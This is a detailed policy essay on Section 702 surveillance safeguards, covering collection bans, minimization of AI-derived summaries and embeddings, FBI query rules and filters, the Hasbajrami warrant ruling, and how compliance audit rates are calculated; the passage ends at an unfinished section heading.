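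The safeguard failed, and on 24 October 2016 the government told the court of "significant noncompliance" with the NSA's rules on searches using Americans' identifiers, according to a passage of the court's opinion reproduced in *Montgomery et al v. Comey et al*. The court had not known the full extent of the noncompliance. The court delayed its yearly approval while the government investigated, and in the spring of 2017 the NSA ended "about" collection. Under its current procedures, the agency must destroy upstream data from before 18 March 2017 whenever anyone recognizes it.

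A 2018 law still let the government restart the practice if the court approved and Congress received notice. Congress removed that option in 2024, and Section 702 now forbids agencies to "intentionally acquire communications that contain a reference to" a target but are not to or from one. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff reported in April 2026 that the practice had not resumed.

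This ban also uses the word "intentionally", but the word weakens it less than it weakens OpenAI's clause on domestic surveillance, because the ban still works as a rule about conduct. To collect messages that only mention a target, an agency has to configure a device to search the body of passing messages. It can hardly do that as a side effect of something else, and an inspector can examine the configuration without having to establish anyone's intent.

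Rules that do not depend on intention also support the ban. The NSA classes any such message as an unauthorized acquisition, regardless of how it was collected, and must destroy it once it is recognized. Analysts must check for this in every message they review. For certain upstream collection, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court requires quarterly reports on how the government monitors compliance with the ban and what it has found.

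The ban may also have held because the NSA gave up little by complying. It had already done without the practice for seven years when Congress prohibited it, and it could still collect everything a target sent or received. A ban on a method that an agency badly wanted would be a harder test of whether such limits hold. The ban also applies only to collection under Section 702, so since June 2026 it has remained in force only through the transition clause that the Congressional Research Service describes. Renewing Section 702 without changes would restore the ban.

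### Germany's filtering duty

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercepts international data traffic in bulk and tries to remove domestic messages before anyone at the agency sees them. In a judgment of 19 May 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany's fundamental rights bind the BND even when it monitors foreigners abroad, and it struck down the existing rules. It also held that the law must require the BND to filter out the communications of Germans and of people in Germany by technical means. The BND must keep its filters in line with the state of the art and promptly delete any such communications it later finds the filters missed.

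On 8 October 2024, the court found a different statute partly unconstitutional. That statute lets the BND monitor traffic between Germany and other countries for cyber threats. Among other defects, it lacked an adequate rule for removing purely domestic messages that the BND picked up incidentally. Parliament has until the end of 2026 to fix it.

This duty is closer to an effect rule than anything in Section 702's targeting limits, because it concerns what remains in the data rather than what the agency was looking for. The NSA argued in 2011 that it had collected domestic messages unintentionally because its filters had missed them. That argument would not excuse a German service from deleting such messages. But the court did not demand a perfect filter, because none exists. A phone number has a country code, but an email address at a foreign provider does not show that its owner lives in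 Munich, and internet traffic between two people in the same city can cross a border. The German rule sets no maximum number of errors. The standard rises as filters improve, but the number of domestic messages that get through still depends on the filter available.

Such a duty also has limited value in case A, because the forty Americans were writing to a foreigner and a filter for purely domestic messages would not remove their emails.

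### Summaries, embeddings and trained models

Minimization rules were developed for records, such as an email with a date or a report with a list of recipients. AI systems produce other kinds of material from those records, and the published rules cover some kinds better than others.

The NSA's procedures come closest to a rule on AI in their definition of "processing". It includes any action by a machine to "identify, curate, label, or organize" acquired information. It excludes presenting information for a person to inspect, as well as producing information and making "affirmative use" of it for intelligence analysis without human inspection. Software that sorts the businessman's mail by subject is processing it, while software that shows an analyst a profile of the freight agent goes beyond processing. But the procedures attach few consequences to this distinction and set no separate retention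 period for what the software produces.

A summary is the easiest product to fit into the rules. The procedures apply to "information", not only to messages, so a summary that repeats what the freight agent wrote should be subject to the same limits as the email. Setting a deletion date is harder, because a profile based on four years of email draws on several certifications, each with its own expiry. The procedures do not specify whether the agency should delete the profile when the oldest source expires or when the newest does, or whether it may treat the profile as a new document containing foreign intelligence and keep it indefinitely.

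The definition of raw data creates a further problem. The National Counterterrorism Center's rules, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court quotes, treat information as raw if an agency has processed it only as far as necessary for someone to evaluate it. A translation would still be raw, but a profile that ranks the broker's contacts by importance arguably would not, because the software has already done some of the evaluating. If so, the profile could be exempt from the restrictions on raw data before any person had considered whether the information about the American was necessary.

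Embeddings are harder to classify. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, which lets a computer find similar texts. Making one is fairly clearly "processing". But an index of embeddings may remain after the agency deletes the emails, and it could still reveal that the freight agent once wrote about a hospital. The NSA's deletion system works from a list of identifiers for the items to be purged, so it could not find the entries to delete in an index that did not record which email each entry came from.

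Agencies already struggle with a simpler version of this problem. When they recall a report because it contains data they should have purged, they also need to find copies of its contents elsewhere. In February 2025 ODNI was still investigating systems that are not mainly used to store reports but might contain recalled information. An AI assistant's search index or saved notes would fit that description.

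The minimization procedures do not restrict activities "necessary to create, test, or conduct technical maintenance of" systems that process or store Section 702 data. An agency could argue that this exception covers training a model on intercepted mail, because the training is necessary to create such a system. The agency would still have to follow the other rules as far as practicable, and a critic could reply that training on Americans' messages is rarely necessary when other text is available. If the agency won the argument, the model might retain traces of emails long after their deletion date, and the published procedures do not require anyone to retrain it.

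It is unclear whether the definition covers inferences. Suppose the system concludes from several emails that the freight agent is short of money. No message contains that statement, so the agency arguably produced the information and never "acquired" it. The sharing rules still seem to cover it, because they apply to any dissemination "based on" information about a U.S. person, which should include a conclusion drawn from that person's mail. The retention rules are less clear. A report could not normally name the freight agent, but the conclusion might stay in the NSA's own files longer than the emails behind it.

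Automatic labels can cause data to be kept longer, even when no new document is created. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described an FBI alert that marked items as empty to help staff manage their work. The deletion software could treat any marked item as reviewed by a person, and reviewed items are deleted later. Some of the marked items were not empty, and the bureau could not tell which marks the alert had made. It switched the alert off in October 2024. The court thought the harm was small because near-empty messages contain little. An AI system that tagged every email by topic could cause the same mistake on a much larger scale.

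AI could also make minimization stricter. The duty to destroy irrelevant information at the earliest practicable point has been weak because people had to read each message first. If software can reliably recognize on arrival that an American's email is about a sick parent and nothing else, destroying it becomes practicable years earlier. An agency that used AI to find valuable messages but not to discard irrelevant ones would have trouble explaining why discarding them was impracticable.

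There is little official guidance on these questions, and no published opinion or procedure appears to address embeddings or trained models. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that in 2024 the FISC found that a new CIA capability for reviewing large volumes of information met the statutory and constitutional requirements. The details are redacted, so it is not clear whether the tool uses AI. According to the March 2025 opinion, a human analyst must review Section 702 information before the NSA disseminates it, and the government must promptly tell the court if it changes that requirement or discovers that information was disseminated without review.

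Human review before dissemination is a sensible safeguard against naming people unnecessarily, because a reviewer can see that a report identifies a freight agent in Houston and ask whether it should. The reviewer is much less likely to notice that the software behind the report relied on an email the agency should have deleted a year earlier.

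## Rules on searching data already collected

In case C, the ban on reverse targeting forbids an analyst from targeting a lawyer's foreign client in order to read the lawyer's mail. But suppose the agency had targeted the client for a genuine reason and stored the lawyer's emails along with everyone else's. A year later, an analyst becomes interested in the lawyer and searches the stored emails for the lawyer's address. The search returns the same messages, but the targeting rules no longer apply. They cover the agency's purpose when it chose the client's account, and nobody there was thinking about the lawyer then.

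Critics call this a backdoor search. In *FISA Section 702* (2026), the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties group, says the FBI, the NSA and the CIA routinely search Section 702 data "for the express purpose" of finding Americans' messages. "Incidental" may be a fair word for how the agencies obtained those messages, but it does not describe a search run in order to read them. The limit on purpose applies before an agency has any interest in the American and no longer applies once that interest develops, so the American then depends on the rules for searches.

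### The standard for a search

FISA defines a query as the use of "one or more terms to retrieve" stored communications that an agency has not yet minimized. A term can be a name, a phone number, an email address or an ordinary keyword. Every FBI query must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. Until 2024 the FBI could also search for evidence of a crime, which no other agency could do. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), a study that Congress ordered from the Justice Department's internal watchdog, divides the standard into three requirements:

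1. **Purpose.** The person searching must be trying to retrieve foreign intelligence. An FBI investigator who looked up the Houston freight agent to help a friend in a business dispute would fail this requirement.
2. **Expected result.** The person must have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to succeed. A customs record showing that the freight agent had shipped valves to the missile-parts buyer would probably be enough.
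3. **Reasonable design.** The search term must not bring in other material unnecessarily. The freight agent's email address would probably pass, while a common surname might return the mail of hundreds of strangers.

Only the purpose requirement depends on the searcher's state of mind, and it works differently from the purpose rules in AI contracts. A user with no particular aim violates the FBI's standard, which requires a good aim, but complies with OpenAI's clause, which only forbids a bad one. This difference mattered because many FBI staff searched Section 702 data without knowing it.

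### The 2018 ruling

For several years after Congress created Section 702, Justice Department reviewers found no significant problems with the FBI's searches. From about 2016, they found a growing number of searches that did not meet the standard. Many came from "batch jobs", in which a user runs a long list of search terms at once under a single justification. For example, staff had checked groups of people for derogatory information without considering whether a search for each person was likely to retrieve foreign intelligence.

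In October 2018 the FISC ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as implemented, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The judge cited "a large number of unjustified queries" for information about Americans, and thought this was partly because people within the FBI and the Justice Department did not share an understanding of what the standard meant. The ruling did not depend on finding that anyone had intended to misuse the data.

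The FBI's records were also inadequate because its staff, unlike staff at the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center, did not have to write down why a search for an American was likely to return foreign intelligence. A reviewer therefore had little to check. While the case was before the court, the government offered to have an attorney approve access to the results of some batch searches but did not offer to require written reasons, according to a summary by the legal publication Lawfare.

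The government appealed, and in 2019 the Court of Review upheld the ruling on record-keeping. Its decision also allows judges to consider how an agency has carried out its current procedures when deciding whether new ones are lawful. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court relied on this point in March 2025. An agency therefore cannot defend its search rules by pointing to their text alone. Enough unjustified searches can make the procedures unlawful, whatever the staff intended. This is partly an effect test, although there is no fixed number of searches at which that happens.

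After losing the appeal, the government required FBI staff to give a written reason for each search that used an American's identifier. The FISC approved the new procedures in September 2019.

### Protesters, donors and January 6 suspects

In 2020 and 2021, the Justice Department found further improper FBI searches for members of Congress, people suspected of involvement in the January 6, 2021 breach of the Capitol, and people arrested during the protests of summer 2020. FBI staff had also run batch searches for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

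In May 2023, the government released a FISC opinion from April 2022 revealing that the FBI had run more than 278,000 noncompliant searches of raw FISA data, according to Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. The court warned that if the violations continued, it might substantially limit how many FBI officials could use the data.

The searches for protesters, suspects, donors and legislators all broke the rules because the people who ran them lacked specific facts suggesting that the searches would retrieve foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime from this particular data. They may still have had a legitimate purpose, such as finding out whether a foreign government was encouraging the protests, and a rule concerned only with purpose would have allowed that search. The requirement to expect a relevant result ruled it out, because an arrest at a protest is no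 reason to think that someone has been corresponding with a foreign intelligence target.

The factual requirement is also easier to enforce. A reviewer who reads "arrested at a protest" in the justification can see that the required facts are missing without deciding whether the investigator was worried about foreign interference or disliked the protesters.

### Misunderstanding or bad purpose?

Misunderstanding and poor software seem to explain most of the improper searches. The Justice Department attributed many of those it found from 2016 onward to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. In later years it also blamed the design of the FBI's systems, which let staff search several databases together and included Section 702 data unless the user opted out. The FBI had chosen this default so that staff would not miss a threat, but it led some to search intercepted messages when they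 meant to check only the bureau's other files.

The FBI's main remedies dealt with causes of this kind:

| Weakness | What the FBI changed |
|---|---|
| Systems included Section 702 data unless the user opted out | Users have had to opt in since mid-2021 |
| One justification could cover a long list of people | An attorney must approve batch jobs of 100 or more searches (2021), later all batch jobs (2023) |
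| Users could pick a reason from a drop-down menu | Users must write out the facts (2021), and must do so before running the search (2023) |
| Staff could search for politicians, journalists and religious leaders without special approval | The deputy director or an attorney must approve, depending on the category (2022) |

The FBI's searches for Americans fell by about 96% in the year after it changed the default search setting and restricted batch jobs, though one large cyber investigation had inflated the earlier figure. The drop suggests that much of the earlier searching was careless or automatic, because a new default would not have stopped people determined to look up their political opponents.

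The FBI itself was responsible for some of the misunderstanding, however. In September 2021, nearly three years after its first ruling on the subject, the FISC still found the bureau's interpretation of the standard "unreasonably lenient". An employee may honestly repeat what a supervisor taught, but it is harder to excuse an institution that keeps an interpretation that lets it search more after a court has told it that its searches are unlawful.

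The totals also count searches rather than decisions to search, and a few decisions to run lists of donors produced more than 19,000 searches. Even if misunderstanding accounts for nearly all the improper searches, it could account for a much smaller share of the improper decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) notes that some defenders of the current rules think violations with an improper motive are rare. They may be right, but the published figures do not separate decisions by motive, and in 2023 the FISC noted that reviewers examined only a fraction of all FBI searches.

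This history suggests that a ban on intentional misuse would not be enough. The more of the violations one attributes to honest mistakes, the fewer such a ban would have covered, even though the donors' names were run through the database in either case.

### What the 2024 act changed

Congress revised the search rules in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which took effect on 20 April 2024. Much of the act turned existing FBI policy into law, including the opt-in setting, written justifications and special approval for batch jobs. The Brennan Center, quoted by The American Prospect (2026), objected that these protocols "had already proven to be insufficient to stop abuse". This is somewhat unfair to the later protocols, since the inspector general found that compliance improved after the FBI adopted them. But RISAA did mainly add procedures, and it left the standard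 for a search much as it was.

The act also added a requirement that FBI staff get approval before searching with an American's identifier, unless the search could help avert a threat to life or serious injury. The FBI has accepted approval only from attorneys, although the law also allows supervisors to give it. The act required the Justice Department to audit each of these searches within 180 days, a duty that was due to end by April 2026. If the FBI searches for a member of Congress, it must promptly tell that member and congressional leaders.

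These approvals apply only to the FBI, whose searches raise the greatest concern because it can use what it finds to prosecute people. The approvals also depend on the facts the investigator includes in the request. An attorney can reject a search for someone whose only connection to the case is a political donation, but cannot easily tell when an investigator has left out the real reason for an otherwise plausible search.

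The act tries to keep politics out of the most sensitive searches by regulating who approves them. The FBI's deputy director must approve any search for a politician, a political organization or a journalist, and political appointees may not take part in the approval. Dan Bongino, who had not been a career FBI employee, became deputy director in March 2025. The FBI told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had received a career appointment through the usual process, so the ban did not apply. The rule is easy to check because it depends on a person's employment category, but that category may reveal little about their political loyalties.

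### Searching for evidence of a crime

RISAA's ban on searches "solely designed" to find evidence of a crime is the act's clearest purpose rule. It replaced a weaker 2018 rule that required the FBI to get a court order before opening the results of certain searches made only for criminal evidence.

The 2018 rule did not work. By September 2021 the FBI had never applied for the order it required, although the Justice Department had reported several cases in which the bureau should have. The FBI had also reported that over one three-month period it made no searches for Americans that sought only criminal evidence, a claim the FISC thought "strains credulity". The requirement was easy to miss or avoid because it applied only when staff classified their own purpose in a certain way.

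The current ban has two exceptions, for threats to life or serious injury and for the government's duties in litigation. For example, a prosecutor must give a defendant any evidence that could help the defense, and the FBI may search Section 702 data to find it. Such searches for Americans rose from 113 to 1,083 in a year, according to The American Prospect. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told the magazine that either the FBI had become far more diligent about defendants' rights or staff were misusing the exception, and made clear she suspected misuse. The total alone doesn't show which is true, but a reviewer could compare each search with an actual criminal case and check whether prosecutors disclosed anything as a result, which is much easier than establishing what the investigator intended.

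### The FBI's advanced filter

All of these safeguards take effect when someone runs a query. But a feature of the FBI's main system for Section 702 data let staff find an American's messages without anyone treating this as a query.

The feature was called the "advanced filter function". A user chose an FBI case number or a targeted account from a drop-down menu or with a search bar. The system could then display a list of "participants", the people who had communicated with the target. At least in the drop-down version, it also showed how many times each participant appeared. The user could select a participant and read that person's communications.

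Suppose an FBI investigator had opened the missile-parts buyer's account this way. The list might have shown that the freight agent in Houston appeared 212 times, and the investigator could have brought up the freight agent's messages with one click. If the investigator had instead typed the freight agent's address into the search box, the rules would have required a written statement of facts and an attorney's approval, and the Justice Department would have audited the search.

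When a user selected a participant in the filter, the system ran a new search of the raw data with that participant's account as the search term. Staff did not treat this as a query, presumably because the filter appeared only to sort results already on the screen. An investigator who has lawfully retrieved a target's mailbox needs no further approval to read its messages sorted by sender.

Justice Department attorneys, who review the FBI's searches, do not have access to this system, though they sometimes see it in use when they visit field offices. The department learned of the filter in August 2024, four months after RISAA took effect. In September the FISC ordered the department to find out whether the filter involved queries, and in February 2025 the department reported that it did.

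By then, the department could not determine how often staff had used the filter improperly because it lacked the historical data. It was still working with the FBI to learn what records existed. At the department's direction, the FBI switched the feature off. The FBI promised that if it ever turned the feature back on, it would notify the court and explain how it would follow the search rules.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described all this in its opinion of 18 March 2025 but still approved the FBI's procedures. It noted that the bureau seemed to be applying the standard better than before, an assessment based on the searches reviewers could see. Goitein (2026) testified to Congress in January that the true number of searches might be much higher than the official one because the FBI had failed to track them all.

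The filter shows how a conduct rule can fail even when nobody tries to evade it. Whether a search was lawful did not depend on the user's motive, but the safeguards worked only if people recognized that the regulated act had occurred. Users saw a list of names and probably had no idea what the software did when they clicked on one. A knowledge rule would have done no better, because only someone who understood how the system retrieved data could have noticed the problem.

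The same opinion describes an NSA system that could automatically search Section 702 data for identifiers the agency was already using for collection under Executive Order 12333. Nobody confirmed that these searches met the NSA's search standard. The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, so a search could have a proper purpose under the order but not under FISA.

The government replied that the NSA's internal policies in practice kept its collection within FISA's definition, and that suspending the automatic searches would "significantly degrade" its intelligence reporting. The judge was not fully persuaded and asked for more information about those policies. The dispute was over whether a purpose approved under one authority could justify a search under another, not over whether searches were taking place.

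### The unpublished ruling of March 2026

A year later, on 17 March 2026, a FISC judge approved another year of Section 702 surveillance but objected to similar tools that agencies had created to help analysts process raw messages. The American Prospect relays a New York Times report, based on talking points that the administration had sent to Congress, that the agencies must redesign their filters to comply with the rules on searches for Americans. The magazine names the FBI and the NSA as users of such filters.

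A later account suggests that the problem closely resembled the one at the FBI. According to *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (VPNLab editorial team, 2026), which summarizes WIRED's reporting, the filters let analysts pull Americans' messages out of intercepted data without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. These accounts do not make clear which tools the judge examined, how many Americans they affected, or whether anyone used them in order to avoid the approvals.

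The opinion would answer at least some of these questions, but the government has not released it. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for its release by mid-May, before Congress voted on renewing Section 702, and the administration refused, according to Wyden. The 180-day legal deadline passed on 13 September. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation from the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General by 6 November.

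EPIC has also tried to obtain the opinion, filing a public records request on 7 October. ODNI agreed about a week later to process it quickly, but then left two follow-up messages unanswered, according to the complaint as described in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026). EPIC sued on 24 November. The order was still unpublished on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Most of the public, and the groups lobbying Congress over the search rules, are therefore debating those rules without the court's latest findings on how the agencies follow them.

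Goitein wants Congress to redefine "query" so that the rules cover a search however the software is designed. According to The American Prospect, the definition would cover any search made for the purpose of accessing or locating information about Americans, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". This would include a click on an American's name in a list. But the words "for the purpose of" would make the rule depend on intent, which it currently does not. In case A, the analyst asks for an arms broker's contacts without trying to find Americans, so the new definition might not cover software that looked up each contact by name. Congress could avoid this by covering any operation that retrieves messages with an American's identifier, whether a person or a program chose the identifier.

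### Hasbajrami and the warrant question

All the approvals RISAA requires come from within the FBI. Many critics want a judge to decide instead, and one federal court has held that the Constitution usually requires a judge's approval.

In September 2011 the authorities arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident of the United States, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a fifteen-year sentence. While he was in prison, the government revealed that some of its evidence derived from Section 702 surveillance. The trial court let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again, keeping his right to appeal.

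In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled that the government did not need a warrant to collect Hasbajrami's emails with foreign targets. But it held that a later search of the stored data was "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that had to be reasonable in itself. The court compared this to an arrest, during which police may seize a person's phone but need a warrant to search it under the Supreme Court's decision in *Riley v. California*.

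The appeals court also noted that the government's interest in a person changes between collection and search. Searching stored data could help the government build a broad picture of an American already under investigation. The court thought it mattered who was searching. An FBI office checking its own files resembles ordinary police work, but an FBI search of a much larger database that another agency built for foreign intelligence raises harder questions. The court sent the case back because it knew too little about the searches to rule on them.

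In February 2025 the trial court held that the government generally needs a warrant to search Section 702 data with an American's identifier. The government relied on an exception for foreign intelligence, which applies if the search has a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and a warrant would hinder the collection of urgent information. The judge accepted that the searches had such a purpose but ruled that they did not meet the urgency requirement. The FBI had run them over many months, and the judge found it "simply inconceivable" that getting a warrant would have frustrated the investigation.

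Purpose was therefore necessary for the exception but not sufficient. The ruling could become a substantial limit if other courts followed it, because the government would have to show why it could not wait for a judge. Some commentators quoted by the Congressional Research Service doubt that the limit would be substantial, since the government could easily produce reasons for urgency in future cases.

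The ruling did not help Hasbajrami himself. The evidence remained admissible because the agents had followed court-approved procedures and could not have known at the time that a judge would later require a warrant. He appealed again, and the case was pending before the Second Circuit in March 2026.

The FISC, by contrast, held in 2024 that the existing search procedures satisfied the Fourth Amendment without a warrant. If the Second Circuit sides with the trial court, agencies could continue to search under the FISC's approval, but federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont could exclude the results as evidence. That would give prosecutors a reason to ask for warrants, but it would have much less effect on intelligence searches that nobody expects to end in a trial.

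### The case for and against a warrant

CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government does not need a warrant to read data it already lawfully owns. It compares searching this data to the FBI getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax authorities in a fraud case. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because federal law generally requires a judge's order before investigators of non-tax crimes can see someone's returns. Congress has therefore decided, for one kind of sensitive record, that lawful possession by one part of the government does not entitle every other part to read it.

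The practical objections are stronger. ODNI argues that agencies often search the data for an American as the first step in assessing a threat, when they may not yet have probable cause. If foreign hackers discuss breaking into an Ohio hospital's network, the FBI may want to search for the hospital's name to learn what the hackers have done, even though it has no reason to suspect the hospital of anything. FBI Director Kash Patel told senators that requiring a warrant to go through this data "in real time" would be incompatible with protecting Americans.

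A warrant rule could make exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent. These would cover many cases like the hospital's, but not all, because the FBI may need to search before it knows whom to warn. The government has not given a figure in its public arguments for how many useful searches would fall outside any reasonable exceptions. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* attributes to the government the claim that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief relies on Section 702, but that claim is about the value of the whole program and does not show how much of it comes from searching for Americans.

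Some evidence suggests that procedures can discourage legitimate searches. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that staff might already be searching too little and missing threats. They cited the paperwork, repeated audits and fear of the penalties for improper searches, which some employees call "FISA jail". But the witnesses were mostly reporting what colleagues had told them. None of those who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, and nobody has studied why the number of searches fell. Witnesses also noted that many searches return nothing, which may make the paperwork seem less worthwhile.

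Congress could require the FBI to get a warrant only to open the results of a search. The FBI could then still check quickly whether it held anything about a person, and the many searches that found nothing would never reach a judge. A list of matches can reveal whether an American has been in contact with a foreign target, but it reveals less than the messages. The FBI would still have the problem of establishing probable cause when a search did find something.

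The Congressional Research Service lists three bills in the current Congress, S. 3893, S. 4082 and H.R. 7901, that it says would require a warrant to access information about Americans. EPIC's *702 Bipartisan Coalition Letter* (2026) endorses two proposals, the SAFE Act from Senators Mike Lee and Dick Durbin and the Protect Liberty Act from Representative Andy Biggs, which would renew Section 702 with a court-order requirement among other reforms. Another bill, H.R. 8035, would extend the program unchanged. All of these bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

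A warrant requirement triggered by the use of an American's identifier would have the same gaps as any other conduct rule with that trigger. It would cover an analyst who becomes interested in a lawyer and searches for the lawyer's address, but not cases A and C, where the analyst searches only for a foreigner.

Search rules could become stricter if Congress does nothing. If the current certification expires in March 2027 without a renewal, the agencies will still hold years of messages. The Congressional Research Service thinks the government would then probably need an individual court order each time it wanted to search them for information about an American.

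## What compliance audits measure

The government's audits report that the agencies follow the surveillance rules about 99% of the time. This seems to contradict a premise of the argument against relying on purpose rules, that people outside an agency can seldom verify its purpose. The figure is probably close to right for the decisions the auditors can see, but it mostly measures how often the paperwork supports a decision, and the audits don't count the Americans whose messages the agencies hold.

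### What an auditor examines

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division review the FBI's U.S. person queries every week, using logs the FBI sends them. For each query, the logs list the search term, the date, the employee's name and the written reason. If something is unclear, the lawyers can email the employee. A separate FBI team checks the same queries against the approval forms, partly to see whether the employee typed the terms the attorney had approved.

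The Justice Department reads the written explanation for each choice of target and asks for supporting documents for some of them. The FBI doesn't have to write down a reason for its searches about foreigners, and the department checks only samples of those searches. Employees who have to explain one months later may not remember why they ran it, according to the department's Office of the Inspector General.

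A written reason is useful evidence because the employee has to state specific facts before seeing any results. Suppose an investigator searches for the freight agent in Houston and writes that a customs record connects the freight agent to the missile-parts buyer. An auditor can look for that record. If it does not exist, the search was improper regardless of the investigator's motive, and the false entry suggests that the motive was bad.

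If the record exists, the auditor knows that the facts justified the search, but not why the investigator ran it. An investigator tracing valves could cite the same record as one with a grudge against the freight agent.

Employees can also learn which reasons pass an audit. The FBI's audit office has developed a training tool, Query Assistant, that scores a proposed search as low, medium or high risk. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that the tool's developers were exploring machine learning to help users write compliant justifications. Such help might make the reasons clearer, but a reason that software helped to write is weaker evidence of what the employee was thinking.

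Auditors mostly find violations that are visible in a log. In the year after RISAA took effect, the department's lawyers found 68 U.S. person queries that failed the legal standard for a search. Of these, 37 contained typing errors, 13 omitted limits such as a restriction to one type of case, and 18 lacked enough supporting facts. The lawyers classed none of the 68 as having an improper purpose, but they found 44 searches that did in their samples of searches about foreigners, 43 of them by one employee. These searches were for junk mail, so that staff could mark it as irrelevant, and presumably nobody had tried to hide that.

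The FBI's disciplinary record is similar. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the bureau decided more than 800 cases of possible misconduct or carelessness in searches. It found six employees negligent, including one who had labeled an American as a foreigner to see the results without having to write a reason. It referred another employee for investigation of suspected intentional or reckless misconduct in searches about members of the media.

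Defenders of the current system could reasonably conclude that deliberate abuse is rare. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board add that every improper search the FBI reviewed in that period was connected to an investigation. This is some evidence against personal snooping, since an employee looking up a former partner would usually have no case to cite. But reviewers would also find few bad motives if such motives were hard to detect, so the low numbers don't show how common they are.

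### The compliance rates

The table gives the main published rates, with the denominator for each.

| What reviewers checked | Period | Compliance rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA targeting | June 2021 to November 2024 | At least 99.82% | Average number of phone numbers and addresses under collection |
| FBI targeting | June 2021 to November 2024 | At least 99.96% | Average number of phone numbers and addresses under collection |
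| FBI U.S. person queries, all rules | April to November 2024 | 98.5% | Queries the FBI labeled as U.S. person queries |
| FBI U.S. person queries, all rules | April 2024 to April 2025 | 98.6% | 9,089 labeled queries, of which 127 broke a rule |
| FBI U.S. person queries, legal standard only | April 2024 to April 2025 | 99.3% | The same 9,089, of which 68 failed |

Reviewers calculate the targeting rates by dividing the number of errors in a six-month period by the average number of phone numbers and addresses under collection, then subtracting the result from 100%. The rates are therefore not the share of targeting decisions that were correct. If the NSA had 350,000 phone numbers and addresses under collection, which is about the number of Section 702 targets in 2025, a rate of 99.82% would mean roughly 630 errors. A late form would count as one error, and so would weeks of collection from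 someone who had moved to the United States.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff conclude from these rates that the agencies overwhelmingly do not target foreigners "without a valid foreign intelligence purpose". The rates support a slightly weaker claim, that analysts nearly always record a valid purpose and that reviewers seldom find a reason to doubt it.

The FBI's query compliance rates also give every violation equal weight, which in some ways makes the bureau look worse than it should. A misspelled name counts as a failure because the employee has no facts to support a search for the misspelling. Only about one query in 500 failed because the employee lacked the necessary facts about the person they meant to search for.

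Two reports provide most of the public evidence about these queries. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General published one of them in October 2025, covering the first year under RISAA. Its staff interviewed 26 people and studied court filings, audits and internal messages. They did not examine individual queries, and relied on the National Security Division's judgment about which were lawful. They found that the FBI had adopted all of RISAA's search reforms and was "no longer engaging in the widespread noncompliant querying" of earlier years, but warned that one year was too short to show that the problems were over.

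The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff report of April 2026 is similarly favorable, but it lacks the standing of the board's earlier reports. The board had a quorum when it approved the start of the project in December 2024, but no board with a quorum voted on the result. The report names only one board member. Its full-year compliance rate comes from the inspector general's review but is printed as 98.66%, whereas 127 failures in 9,089 queries give 98.60%.

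The FISC's favorable comment about the FBI's searches in March 2025 also drew on Justice Department reviews, which in this case covered 17 field divisions. All three assessments therefore depend heavily on the same group of lawyers, working from FBI records. Those lawyers deserve some trust, since they uncovered many of the bureau's past violations. But the agreement among the three bodies provides much less independent confirmation than it seems to.

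### Comparing the totals

The FBI reported 57,094 U.S. person queries in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, with each year running from December to November. These figures count distinct search terms, so ten searches for the same email address count as one.

Older figures counted every FBI search. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* cites up to 3.4 million for 2021 and more than 200,000 for 2022. The newer method counts distinct search terms, which gives about 2.96 million and 119,383 for those years. The article describes the newer figure as an approximation of how many Americans the FBI searched for, but a person with two phone numbers and an email address could be counted three times.

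Critics and defenders can both make mistakes by mixing the two counting methods. Just Security's calculated fall of 97.5%, from more than 200,000 queries, mixes them. The decline is still real by the newer method alone, at about 95% from 2022 to 2024. The 9,089 queries in the compliance audit include repeats, so they should not be compared with the 5,518 or 7,413 terms in the yearly totals.

The FBI's figures also can't simply be added to those of the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center. The other three agencies count terms they approved or used, and staff may never have searched for some of the approved terms. The NSA's count omits searches that retrieve only information about messages, such as who sent them and when.

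In its letter to Congress, the FBI reported the rise of about a third in 2025 but did not explain it, according to The Record. Searches for criminal evidence under RISAA's exceptions increased by nearly 1,000, which may account for part of the rise, although that count includes repeats.

The number of "sensitive" queries, which concern people or groups in politics, the media or religion, rose much faster, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff that it had not formally studied why, but suggested "significant operational need" and employees' growing familiarity with the rules. The inspector general's review gives a different figure, 1,075 for the year to April 2025, probably because it includes repeats and an extra category the FBI uses for other delicate matters. None of these figures shows how many searches concerned journalists,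 for example, or how many of those journalists were suspected of anything.

### Searches outside the audit

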